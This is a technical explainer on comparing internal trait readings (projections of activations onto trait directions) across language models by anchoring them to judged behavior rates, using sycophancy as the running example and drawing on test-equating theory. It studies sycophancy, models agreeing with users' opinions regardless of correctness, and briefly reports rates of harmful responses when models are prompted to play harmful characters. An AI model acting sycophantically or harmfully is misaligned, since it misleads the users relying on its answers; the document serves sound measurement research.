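# Anchoring internal trait scales to behavior rates on shared prompt sets

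## Trait directions, projections and judged behavior

Researchers can measure a trait such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion whether or not it is correct, in a language model's behavior or in its internal state. To measure behavior, they give the model a set of prompts and have a judge, either a person or a second language model, mark the responses that show the trait. The share of responses marked is the model's behavior rate on those prompts. To measure the internal state, they calculate how far it lies along a direction associated with the trait as the model processes text. Apart from the judge's errors, a behavior rate of 30 percent means roughly the same thing for any two models that answer the same prompts. The internal measurement doesn't have the same meaning across models, so anchoring tries to give it one by relating each model's internal scale to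 its behavior.

The internal number is useful enough to justify this effort. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, compute it from a chatbot's instructions alone, before the chatbot responds. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use a similar number to track, turn by turn, how models drift away from their usual helpful persona in long conversations.

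### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B and 48 in Gemma-3-12B. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward component, which works on one token at a time. Both take the current vector as input and add their output to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes as a communication channel that all the components share.

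Here, an activation is the residual-stream vector at a given token after a given layer. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that layer and the ones before it have added. Its length is the residual norm.

### Building a trait direction

A trait direction is a vector in a model's activation space that points from the activations typical of responses that avoid the trait toward those typical of responses that show it. The usual method comes from Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on persona vectors, and several later papers have adopted it with small changes. Karny and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and described each step.

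They began with five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions given to a model before a conversation starts. Each pair has one prompt that asks for the trait and one that asks for its opposite. For empathy, one prompt tells the model to respond with deep understanding and genuine care, while the other tells it to keep to the facts and treat the person's emotional state as irrelevant. They also used questions that could bring out the trait, such as how to support a close friend who has just lost a job. Asking 40 questions under each of the ten system prompts produced 400 responses per trait.

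Models do not always follow system prompts, so a judge (here GPT-4.1-mini) scored every response from 0 to 100 for the trait. Karny and colleagues kept responses to trait-promoting prompts only if they scored above 50, and responses to trait-avoiding prompts only if they scored below 50. Any errors by the judge therefore affect the trait direction computed from the remaining responses.

The rest is averaging. For each response they took the mean activation over its tokens, which leaves one vector per layer. They averaged these vectors over the responses they had kept on each side, and subtracted:

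trait direction = mean activation of trait-showing responses − mean activation of trait-avoiding responses

The subtraction does most of the work. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) put a model through 948 situations involving social pressure, each under several personas, and compared the raw activations. Two personas facing the same situation gave activations with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point exactly the same way. Nearly everything in an activation, then, is content that the trait has nothing to do with, and sycophancy is a small shift on top. When both sides answer the same questions, the shared content mostly cancels. (The filter can upset this a little, since it may remove different questions from the two sides.)

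Other versions apply the same logic with a different contrast. Lu and colleagues generated 1,200 responses for each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and had a judge discard those that did not take on the role. They then subtracted the average role from the model's default behavior. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, replaced the two-sided contrast with a regression. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a personality questionnaire as 406 fictional characters and fitted the direction that best predicts the scores.

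### The projection

To read the trait from a new piece of text, researchers take its activation *a* and the trait direction *b* and compute the projection:

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖

Here *a* · *b* is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) and ‖*b*‖ is the length of *b*. The result is the component of the activation along the trait direction.

Suppose activations had three entries instead of several thousand, with the sycophancy direction *b* = (2, 1, 2) and a response's activation *a* = (6, −4, 5). Their dot product is 12 − 4 + 10 = 18. The length of *b* is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so the projection is 18 / 3 = 6. A second response with activation (1, 4, 0) has a dot product of 6 and a projection of 2. Within this model, the first response is four units further along the sycophancy direction than the second.

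Four units of what, though? The figure depends on several things that have nothing to do with how sycophantic the response is.

The reading depends on how the formula treats the length of *b*. Without dividing by this length, the reading is 18. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, divide by the squared length in a related calculation, which would give 2. Such conventions alone can produce large gaps between models. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), comparable interventions used coefficients of 8 to 14 in Llama and 200 to 1,200 in Gemma, and the paper attributes most of the gap to only one set of vectors having unit length. Mean differences also vary in length when the convention is the same. Across the Qwen3 series, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation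 Real?*, found that the length of the raw difference vector ranged from 12 to 27 percent of the residual norm, with no clear relation to model size.

Dividing by ‖*b*‖ fixes that problem, but the projection still depends on the length of *a*, which changes from layer to layer. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the vector tends to grow. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports exponential growth with depth in every model it tested, though the pattern differs even within one model family. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured the mean residual norm at five layers and found that it rose from the first to the last by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. In Llama, an activation that kept the same angle to the trait direction would therefore have a projection almost nine times larger at the last of those layers than at the first, for the same text.

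Token position also matters. Some researchers average over the whole response, some average over the prompt, and others use only the last token before the response. *Persona Matters* (2026) computed its directions all three ways before choosing the response average. Karny and colleagues built their directions from response averages but took readings at the final token of the system prompt. They noticed that shorter prompts gave scores of larger magnitude than longer prompts with equivalent content. They suspect noise but did not establish the cause.

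### Two models, two sets of axes

The differences between models are much larger. At matching layers, *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* found residual norms 4.8 to 20.1 times larger in GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, report that the average variance of a single activation entry among texts of the same class is about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, or standard deviations of about 0.1 and roughly 63 to 84. The numerical format of the weights may also matter. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports a residual norm of about 430 in a Qwen model compressed to 4 bits, against about 50 in 16-bit models, and attributes the gap to compression, though other differences between the models may also contribute.

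Projections can change in size without any change in behavior. Most current models normalize the length of the residual-stream vector before each component uses it. Multiplying the starting vectors and every component's output by ten therefore leaves the normalized inputs the same (up to a tiny constant that guards against division by zero), and the model gives the same answers. Its projections, however, are all ten times larger, so a reading of 6 becomes 60.

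A model with smaller activations can be more sycophantic than one with larger activations. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) worked with Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, and scaled their interventions down tenfold for Qwen because its activations are smaller. Their test offers the model two answers to a philosophical question after the user has stated an opinion. Qwen picked the user's side 84 percent of the time, and Gemma did so 59.7 percent of the time.

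A natural thought is to sidestep all this by using one trait direction for both models. It does not work, because the two activation spaces have no axes in common. Often they do not even have the same number of dimensions. Where they do, the 17th entry in one model still has no particular relation to the 17th entry in the other. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives the algebra in a line. Rotate every activation *h* by a matrix *Q*, and apply the reverse rotation to the weights *W* that use it:

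(*hQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*W*) = *hW*

The next component receives exactly what it received before. *ARO* (2026) extends this to a whole transformer. With a suitable form of normalization, one can rotate all the matrices that touch the residual stream together without changing the model's function. Little in training therefore favors one orientation over another. In practice the freedom is not quite total, because normalization often includes a separate gain for each entry and common training algorithms favor some axes over others (*Off-Axis, On Purpose*, 2026). But these effects do not line up the axes of two separately trained models.

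Researchers can fit a map from one model's space to another's. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) argues that models agree approximately up to a rotation, and uses a set of shared concepts to find the rotation. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps on 12,800 neutral texts. Directions for reading truthfulness and sentiment kept 81 to 91 percent of their above-chance performance when carried into another model. They measured performance by how often a text with the concept outscored a text without it inside the receiving model. This measure depends only on how the texts rank, so multiplying every score by ten would not change it. Good transfer is therefore evidence that two models encode a concept in corresponding places, but it does not show how much of the trait one unit stands for in each model.

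### Reading and steering

A projection is a measurement and leaves the model alone. Steering intervenes: researchers add a multiple of the trait direction to the activations while the model is running and see what happens to the responses. In symbols,

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where *v* is the trait direction scaled to length 1 and α sets the strength of the push. In the three-number example, a push of α = 3 adds (2, 1, 2) to the activation (6, −4, 5), giving (8, −3, 7), and the projection goes from 6 to 9. That much is arithmetic. Whether the model then flatters its user more is an empirical question. (The strength α has a unit problem of its own, since *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that the same α can be negligible in one model and overwhelming in another.)

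A direction can work for one of the two uses but not the other, because it may track a trait through something that merely accompanies it. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a family of directions that starts with the plain mean difference, which the recipe above produces, and gives progressively less weight to dimensions along which texts of the same class vary widely. The best directions for reading truthfulness and sentiment were well away from the mean difference. They ranked a text with the concept above a text without it 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 percent for the mean difference and 50 percent by chance.

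The direction that read truthfulness best was worse for steering. At equal disruption to unrelated text, it shifted the model's answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best reader steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered better than either, though that advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts for reading and steering matched. This evidence is limited to three models and two concepts, neither of them sycophancy, but it suggests that a standard trait direction is better for steering a model than for measuring the trait, and that its projections are probably noisier than they need to be.

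### The comparison problem

Suppose researchers build a sycophancy direction separately in each of two models. Model A's responses have an average projection of 6, and model B's have an average of 40. Which model is more sycophantic?

A reading of 6 in model A and 40 in model B doesn't show which model is more sycophantic, because the two scales may have different zero points and unit sizes. Suppose model A's clearly honest responses average 2 and its clearly sycophantic ones 7, while model B's average 35 and 85. A's reading is then four fifths of the way from its honest end to its sycophantic end, and B's is only a tenth of the way. Even these corrected figures wouldn't settle which model is more sycophantic, since the two models may have acted out "sycophantic" to different degrees in the responses used to set the endpoints.

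Methods for comparing trait projections across models fall into three groups. The first rescales each model's projections using the average and spread of that model's own readings. The second has all the models answer the same prompts and fits, for each model, a curve from projection to behavior rate or judged score. Ma and colleagues do something close to this when they place a model's neutral state between two extremes that a judge has scored. The third uses steering, and treats pushes in two models as equal when they produce the same behavior.

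These measurements all require access to a model's internals, which the developers of leading commercial models generally do not give to outsiders. Published tests therefore use mostly open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Lu and colleagues chose Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B for this reason, and acknowledge that none of them is a frontier model. Wu and colleagues covered 17 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. A developer could run the same measurements on its own closed models, but outside researchers could not check the results.

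## Theory of a common scale for two models

Projections from two models become comparable once researchers know what behavior goes with each of them. The simplest way to write that down is a curve for each model that turns a projection into the chance that a response shows the trait. A natural choice is the logistic function:

*P*(*s*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(*s* − *c*)))

Here *s* is the projection, and *b* and *c* are constants specific to the model. The chance of the behavior is 50 percent when *s* equals the midpoint *c*, and the slope *b* sets how fast the chance rises with *s*. The curve is steepest at *c* and almost flat far from it, near zero well below *c* and near 100 percent well above. The odds are the chance of the behavior divided by the chance of its absence, and their natural logarithm is *b*(*s* − *c*). Each extra unit of projection therefore adds *b* to the log-odds, whatever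 the starting projection.

The curve has long been used in educational testing. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) gives the general form for test questions, where the chance of a right answer rises with the test taker's ability. This form includes an extra number for guessing, which some trait tests also need. In the two-answer test that Kelkar and colleagues used, a model that ignored the user's opinion might still choose the answer that matches it about half the time. Its curve would then start near 50 percent, and *c* would mark the point where the curve is halfway between that floor and 100 percent. The examples below leave the floor out.

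There is also a reason to expect this shape from the way language models choose words. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If only "Yes" (logit *u*) and "No" (logit *w*) are in play, the chance of "Yes" is

*e*ᵘ / (*e*ᵘ + *e*ʷ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u* − *w*)))

If moving the activation along the trait direction changes *u* − *w* at a constant rate, the probability of "Yes" is exactly a logistic function of the projection.

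In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved a version of this for many tokens at once. As the steering dose grows, the total probability of tokens that belong to the target concept rises along a hyperbolic tangent, which is a logistic curve shifted and stretched. The dose enters through a function that may be nonlinear, so the result is S-shaped but may not be exactly logistic. The proof makes the strong assumptions that each concept is its own separate set of tokens, each context contains only one concept, and the model has learned its training probabilities perfectly. It also assumes that the logits depend linearly on the activation, with no later layers or normalization in between. In addition, the theorem is about token probabilities, while a judge scores a whole response. Still, the theorem makes the logistic curve a reasonable first guess,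 and most judge-scored curves in real models have this shape.

### Two invented models

Take two invented models whose sycophancy readings on some response are 6 and 40. All the other figures are invented too.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean projection on the reference set | 2 | 20 |
| Standard deviation (SD) | 2 | 10 |
| Midpoint *c* | 6 | 30 |
| Slope *b* | 1 | 0.1 |
| Residual norm | 40 | 200 |

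The usual way to standardize a reading is to subtract the model's mean and divide by its SD, which gives the z-score. The z-score is (6 − 2)/2 = 2 for A and (40 − 20)/10 = 2 for B, so the two responses look identical on the standardized scale.

Their chances of being sycophantic differ. A's reading is at its midpoint, so the chance is 50 percent. B's reading is 10 units above its midpoint, so the log-odds are 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the chance is 73 percent. The gap is wider at a z-score of zero, where the chance is 1.8 percent in A and 27 percent in B.

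If the same curves also predict what steering does, which model is easier to make sycophantic depends on the unit used to measure the push. Moving from the mean reading to a 50 percent rate takes 4 raw units for A (from 2 to 6) and 10 for B (from 20 to 30), so B needs a push two and a half times as large. But B needs only half as large a push as A when it is measured in standard deviations (1 versus 2) or as a share of the residual norm (5 percent versus 10 percent).

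### When equal z-scores mean equal rates

Write *m* for a model's mean projection. A reading with z-score *z* is *s* = *m* + SD·*z*, and putting this into the log-odds gives

*b*(*s* − *c*) = *b*·SD · (*z* − (*c* − *m*)/SD)

Two quantities now describe the model. The product *b*·SD is the gain in log-odds per standard deviation, and the ratio (*c* − *m*)/SD is the distance from the mean to the midpoint in standard deviations. Because the logistic function always rises, two models have the same rate at a given *z* only if they have the same log-odds there. Both log-odds are straight lines in *z*, and two straight lines coincide only if they have the same slope and cross zero at the same place. So equal z-scores mean equal rates at every level if and only if the models have the same *b*·SD and the same (*c* − *m*)/SD.

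In the example, the models differ in both slope and midpoint. A has a slope of 2 and a midpoint of 2, and B has a slope of 1 and a midpoint of 1, so the log-odds are 2(*z* − 2) in A and *z* − 1 in B. These lines meet at *z* = 3, where both rates are 88 percent. At the same z-score, B is more sycophantic below 3 and A is more sycophantic above it. If only the midpoints differed, the lines would be parallel and the same z-score would never give both models the same rate.

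Standardizing does not itself bring these two quantities closer together, because the mean and SD describe how the readings are distributed over the reference set, while *b* and *c* describe how readings relate to behavior. If a more provocative reference set doubles A's SD, the z-scores change even though the model has not.

The same algebra applies to the residual norm. If researchers express pushes from the mean as a fraction of the norm, equal fractions give equal rates when *b* × norm and (*c* − *m*)/norm both match. In the example, the norm is 20 times the SD in both models, so dividing by the norm gives the same error as dividing by the SD. In real models that ratio could differ between models, and the two rescalings would then also give different results from each other.

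Since the curves are known, one can link the readings through behavior instead of standardizing them. Setting the two log-odds equal, *s*_A − 6 = 0.1(*s*_B − 30), gives *s*_B = 10*s*_A − 30, so a reading of 6 in A corresponds to 30 in B. Matching z-scores instead gives *s*_B = 5*s*_A + 10, which maps 6 to 40.

### Averages over many prompts

Each calculation so far has used one reading. Published comparisons usually report an average over a prompt set, and the chance of the behavior at the average projection generally differs from the average chance across the prompts.

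Suppose half of A's responses have a projection of 0 and half have 4, which gives the required mean of 2 and SD of 2. Their chances of showing the behavior are 0.25 percent and 11.9 percent, so the average rate is 6.1 percent, compared with a chance of only 1.8 percent at the average projection of 2. The average rate is higher because the curve bends upward below its midpoint, so responses with above-average projections raise the rate more than those with below-average projections lower it. Above the midpoint, the curve bends downward, and the average rate is lower than the chance at the average projection.

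Even the mean and SD together do not determine the rate. If 80 percent of A's responses have a projection of 1 and the other 20 percent have a projection of 6, the mean and SD are both still 2, but the average rate is now 10.5 percent, nearly all of it from the 20 percent of responses that reach the midpoint. An average projection is therefore a poor summary of a trait that shows up mainly on a few provocative prompts. It is safer to convert each projection to a chance first and then average the chances.

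Prompts can also differ in their curves. In the model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the effect of a given dose depends on the context. If half the prompts have a midpoint of 4 and half a midpoint of 8, a reading of 8 gives a 98 percent chance on the first half and a 50 percent chance on the second, for an average of 74 percent. A single curve with its midpoint at 6 would give 88 percent. Pooling prompts with different midpoints flattens the curve, so an apparent difference in *b* between two models may come partly from how much the prompts vary in each.

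The bend also matters for methods that replace the curve with a straight line. Ma and colleagues score responses under trait-promoting and trait-avoiding instructions, then estimate the neutral score by linear interpolation, based on where the neutral activation lies between the other two. If the anchors in model A had projections of 0 and 12, with rates of 0.2 and 99.8 percent, a neutral mean of 2 would receive 17 percent by interpolation, against 1.8 percent on the curve. Their theory assumes that scores are linear only for limited shifts in the activation, with an error that may grow with the square of the shift, and two opposite instructions can put the anchors far apart. However, a judge's graded score from 0 to 100 may follow a straight line better than a yes-or-no rate does.

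### From observed readings to steering

The two-model example assumed that a curve fitted to observed projections also predicts the effect of a push, but a good fit alone does not guarantee this.

The projection reading and the steering push must apply to the same layer and the same tokens. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) nearly meets this condition. It measures projections at layer 20, averaged over the response, and adds the steering vector at layer 20 while the model writes the response. It also records a judge's trait score and the model's choice, such as how much money it shares in a Dictator Game, where one player decides how to split a sum with another. If the reading came from layer 30 instead, a push of 4 at layer 20 would not simply add 4 to it, because the layers in between transform the changed activation. Even at the same layer, the average can move by more or less than the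 push, because a steered model writes different text, which affects later activations.

The projection must also help cause the behavior. A user who states an opinion forcefully might raise a model's sycophancy projection and separately raise its tendency to agree. The fitted slope would then combine the projection's own effect with this separate one. If only 40 percent of A's slope were causal, pushing the projection up by 4 from its mean would raise the log-odds from −4 to −2.4 and the rate to 8 percent, not the 50 percent that the fitted curve predicts. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) treats the correspondence between activations and behavior as correlational until an intervention confirms it, and notes that replacing an activation changes the output only if that activation carries the effect of the input.

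Frising and Balcells found directions that detected personality traits well and reliably steered the model's answers in forced-choice tasks, but those directions had little influence on open-ended writing or when the prompt contained additional context. A curve fitted to the readings could not have predicted this difference, because the direction was the same in every case.

Finally, steering must keep the model's activations among those it produces on its own. Keeping the projection within its natural range does not guarantee this. Model A may often reach 6 without steering, but a response that does so also differs from an average one in other dimensions. Steering adds 4 along one direction and leaves the rest of that layer's activation unchanged, which may give a combination that no prompt produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025)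 calls an activation divergent if it falls outside the set that inputs of the intended class naturally produce. Some divergent activations are harmless, but others switch on what the paper calls hidden pathways, parts of the network that stay inactive on ordinary inputs in that context and influence behavior only under the intervention. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* tests one remedy, which is to move along the curved surface on which natural activations lie instead of in a straight line.

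The logistic model becomes meaningless at very large doses. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as the dose grows without limit, a transformer's output comes to depend only on the steering vector, not the prompt. In that limit, every prompt produces the same output distribution, so a behavior rate over a set of prompts describes only that one distribution.

### Order, distance and zero

The claims a converted reading can support depend on its type of scale. In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens sorted scales by the claims they allow, and Moses still starts from his scheme. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

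Within one model, a rising curve is enough to rank readings, because a higher projection goes with a higher chance of sycophancy. Across models, z-scores can give the wrong ranking. A reading of *z* = 2 in model A corresponds to a 50 percent chance of sycophancy, while a lower reading of *z* = 1.5 in model B corresponds to a 62 percent chance.

Whether projections have equal intervals depends on the quantity being measured. Moving A from 2 to 4 raises its rate by 10 percentage points, and moving it from 4 to 6 raises it by 38, but each step adds exactly 2 to the log-odds. If the logistic model is right, equal differences in projection therefore correspond to equal differences in log-odds but not in rates. Moses describes a similar conflict in testing, where some people defend raw scores as an interval scale and others defend abilities estimated from a logistic model. Under one model, the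 two cannot both be interval scales, because the relation between them is not linear.

Ratio claims about projections are unsupported because a projection of zero means only that the activation has no component along the trait direction. In the example, a projection of zero corresponds to a behavior rate of 0.2 percent in A and 4.7 percent in B. A behavior rate does have a true zero, and so does a steering dose, since a dose of zero means no steering. One dose can therefore be twice another, but doubling the dose doesn't necessarily double the effect.

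Psychologists have argued for over a century about claims that a scale has equal steps. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who built the first widely used intelligence test, conceded that their scale only ranked children, but wrote that the ranking was equivalent to a measure for practical purposes. Similarly, the test theorists Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick judged an interval scale by its usefulness in 1968. Critics have since asked test makers to check the interval assumption against data. For trait readouts, judging the scale by its usefulness seems more workable, provided that researchers name the unit (log-odds or percentage points) in which they claim equal steps.

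### Linking scales in educational testing

Test makers have a developed theory of when a score on one test can be used in place of a score on another. Holland's *A Framework and History for Score Linking* divides methods of linking scores into predicting, scale aligning and equating. Predicting uses one score to make the best guess about another. Scale aligning puts two sets of scores on a common scale, for instance by giving them the same mean and standard deviation. Equating aims to make scores interchangeable for every purpose.

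Matching z-scores is scale aligning. The psychologist Truman Kelley recommended it in 1914 for comparing two ways of grading handwriting, and later credited Francis Galton with using a version of it decades earlier. Kelley was replying to a proposal to multiply each set of scores until the averages were equal, and he showed that this could give absurd results. In the example, multiplying A's readings by 10 would also equalize the means, but it would turn a reading of 6 into 60, and a reading of 60 in B corresponds to a 95 percent chance of sycophancy.

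The meaning of aligned scores depends on who took the tests. Suppose pupils at one school take a hard test, pupils at another take an easy one, and each school standardizes its own results. The average score is now zero at both schools, which removes the effect of test difficulty but also any difference in average ability. Standardizing each model on its own responses likewise sets both averages to zero, removing the difference in average sycophancy that researchers wanted to measure.

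There are two standard ways around this. One is to give both groups an anchor test in addition to their own tests. Judged behavior on a shared prompt set can serve as the anchor, provided that the prompts and the judge work the same way for both models. The other is to have the same people take both tests. For models, this would mean running one fixed collection of texts through both and standardizing each model on those readings. A model's own responses could then average well above or below zero. However, this design still compares how the models represent text they read, and *b* and *c* may differ between them.

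### Why a regression runs only one way

A tempting shortcut is to collect projections from both models on the same prompts and fit a regression that predicts one from the other. With *r* for the correlation between the two sets of readings, the aligned and predicted values for a reading *x* in A are

aligned: *m*_B + (SD_B/SD_A)(*x* − *m*_A)

predicted: *m*_B + *r*(SD_B/SD_A)(*x* − *m*_A)

The only difference is the factor *r*. Suppose it is 0.6. Alignment maps A's reading of 6 to 40 in B, and the reverse formula maps 40 back to 6. Regression maps 6 to 20 + 0.6 × 5 × 4 = 32. Predicting A from B then gives 2 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 12 = 3.44, so the round trip removes most of the reading's distance from the mean. Unless the correlation is perfect, each prediction shrinks toward the mean because an extreme reading in one model usually goes with a less extreme one in the other. Edward Thorndike and Arthur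 Otis argued against using regression to find comparable scores in 1922.

Calibration curves are also regressions, because they predict behavior from a projection. They can still yield a symmetric link if researchers use A's curve to convert A's projection to a rate, then invert B's curve to convert that rate to B's projection. This method converted 6 to 30 above, and reversing it converts 30 back to 6. Moses describes the same construction for tests, where it relies on expected scores that depend exactly on ability.

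A symmetric link can still be wrong, because random error in the projections flattens the fitted curves. In a straight-line regression, if noise makes up half the variance of the readings, the fitted slope is half the true slope. Noise also flattens a logistic fit. If A's readings are noisier than B's, A's fitted *b* will be too small relative to B's, and the link will be wrong in both directions even though the two directions are consistent with each other.

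### Which requirements trait readouts can meet

*Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) sets out five requirements for equating. The tests must measure the same construct and be equally reliable. The conversion must be symmetric. A test taker must have no reason to prefer one test over the other (equity), and the conversion must be the same whichever group supplied the data (population invariance). The list in Moses adds equal measurement conditions and requires reliability to be high as well as equal.

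Researchers can largely ensure symmetry and equal conditions through design. They can choose an invertible link and give every model the same prompts, instructions and sampling settings. But they cannot control some conditions, such as the kind of preparation test takers have had, which Moses lists. The developers of one model may have trained it on prompts much like those in the test, while the developers of another did not.

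It is much harder to establish that the two models' directions measure the same construct. Researchers can use one recipe for both models and still get directions that capture different mixtures of traits. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering with a direction for nervousness raised the nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8, but it also raised carelessness from 2.8 to 18.2. *PERSONA* describes this side effect as small and predictable, at 18 percent of the main effect, but a comparison between models would require that share to be similar in both. The recipe can also fail. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports traits for which the standard procedure produced no usable direction, and one direction that was recovered by taking it from a related fine-tuned version of the model. It leaves open whether its overall map of traits carries over to other models.

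Researchers can at least measure reliability by splitting a prompt set in half, computing each model's average projection on both halves, and repeating this over many splits to see how far the halves disagree. If one model's averages are noisier, adding prompts will help. Holland points out, in discussing short and long forms of a test, that putting scores on the scale of a more reliable test does not make them more reliable, and the same applies to rescaling a model's averages.

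Equity has no clear counterpart, because a model can't choose whose trait direction to use. A weaker version requires that, among responses with the same true level of the trait, A's converted readings and B's readings have the same average and spread. Judges could check this roughly by sorting responses by apparent level, but their scores also contain errors, and Holland considers equity hard to test even for exams.

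Population invariance is the most useful requirement in practice because researchers can test it by computation. They can fit the link separately on political opinions, factual questions and requests for feedback, and see whether it changes. Dorans and Holland introduced root-mean-square measures of these differences. Suppose the link for all prompts converts A's reading of 6 to 40 in B, while the links for two equally large groups of prompts convert it to 34 and 46. Each group is off by 6, so the root-mean-square difference is 6, or 0.6 of B's standard deviation. A conversion that varies this much by topic doesn't support a general statement about the two models.

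Test theorists have disagreed about whether a conversion between tests can hold for every group. John Flanagan wrote in 1951 that comparability for all types of groups was "strictly and logically impossible", whereas William Angoff held twenty years later that a conversion should not depend on whose data produced it. Trait readouts are closer to Flanagan's case. In Holland's scheme, the closest match is a concordance, such as the table that matches scores on the ACT and the SAT, two American college admission tests with different specifications. That table is based on more than 100,000 students who took both tests, and colleges can use it for applicants who resemble those students. A link between two models' projections likewise holds for prompts that resemble those used to build it.

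## Measuring trait rates on a shared prompt set

Researchers can only estimate the behavior rate they use to anchor a projection. Suppose a judge marks 20 percent of a model's responses as sycophantic. A different set of prompts on the same topics, or a second run on the same prompts, would have given a somewhat different figure. The judge also mislabels some responses, and a prompt that tests sycophancy in one model may test something else in another. These errors carry over into every comparison that uses the rate as an anchor.

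### Building the prompt set

The prompts should be different from the ones used to produce the trait direction. A direction built from particular questions partly reflects their wording and topics, so its projections will probably track behavior better on those questions than on new ones. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) studies how pushing a model toward one trait changes its others. For each of 24 traits, it uses 50 questions to change the model and a separate set of at least 100 to measure the result, with 3,683 test questions in total.

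They also checked that each question measured the intended trait. Every question had two reference answers, one strong in the trait and one weak, and a judge scored both on all the other traits too. If the answers differed clearly on more than one unintended trait, they removed the question, had a model rewrite it and kept the version with the least overlap.

Prompts on which every model scores near 0 or 100 percent give little information about how the models differ. When Lu and colleagues asked harmful questions without added instructions, only 0.5 to 4.5 percent of responses were harmful. On 200 prompts, 0.5 percent is a single response. When they added instructions to play a harmful character, the rates rose to between 65.3 and 88.5 percent. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses the logistic curve from test theory to explain that a question gives the most information about a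 model when its difficulty is close to the model's level. If *p* is the chance of the behavior on a prompt, the information about the model's log-odds is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 at 50 percent and about 0.02 at 2 percent, so one prompt at 50 percent gives as much information as about thirteen at 2 percent.

No prompt will elicit the trait 50 percent of the time in every model, so the set needs prompts that range from mild to provocative. Hunter and colleagues treated a trait as stuck at an end of the scale if more than half of the unmodified model's scores were 5 or below, or 95 or above. Prompts chosen this way don't resemble ordinary use, so a 40 percent rate on provocative prompts is useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often users encounter the behavior.

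All the models should answer under the same settings, because changing the settings can change the rate as much as switching models can. The clearest example is sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are by dividing its logits before they are converted to probabilities. In a test with two one-word answers, a model that gives the sycophantic answer 20 percent of the time at a temperature of 1.0 gives it 9 percent of the time at 0.6 and never at zero.

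Published studies don't agree on these settings. Hunter and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0, cut responses off at 512 tokens and turned off one model's step-by-step reasoning mode. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, sampled at temperature 0.6, repeated each experiment five times and had a GPT model score the answers on a 5-point scale. A short length limit can make a model look more sycophantic if it opens with praise and reaches its criticism late. Lu and colleagues measured default behavior with four neutral system prompts (such as "Respond as yourself") and once with none, so the result at least doesn't depend on a single wording.

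### Scores, labels and cutoffs

A judge can give each response a score from 0 to 100 or a yes-or-no label. Scores keep the difference between mild and blatant sycophancy, but turning them into a behavior rate requires a cutoff, and the choice of cutoff can decide which model looks worse. Here are invented scores for 100 responses from each of two models:

| Judge's score | Responses from model A | Responses from model B |
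|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 60 | 35 | 5 |
| 90 | 5 | 15 |

If a score above 50 counts as sycophantic, the rates are 40 percent for model A and 20 percent for model B. With a cutoff of 75 they are 5 and 15 percent, and with a cutoff of 25 they are equal. The mean scores, 28.5 and 25.5, don't show how the comparison changes with the cutoff. Model A is often moderately sycophantic and model B is occasionally extremely so, and no single number shows both patterns. Researchers should at least fix the cutoff before they see the results and also report the rates at other cutoffs.

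When the judge is asked for a label instead of a score, the wording of the question sets the cutoff. "Does the response endorse the user's false claim?" is easier to apply consistently than "How sycophantic is this response?", and it doesn't require the judge to use numbers the same way each time. A yes-or-no question also suits the usual correction for judge error, which in its simplest form assumes two labels.

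Hunter and colleagues kept the scores and stretched the ends of the scale instead. They converted each score *s* to the log-odds of (*s* + 0.5)/101 and averaged the results. On the log-odds scale, moving from 0 to 5 counts about as much as moving from 50 to 92. This helps when real differences are squeezed into the ends of the original scale, but it also magnifies small, possibly meaningless differences between a judge's 0 and 5.

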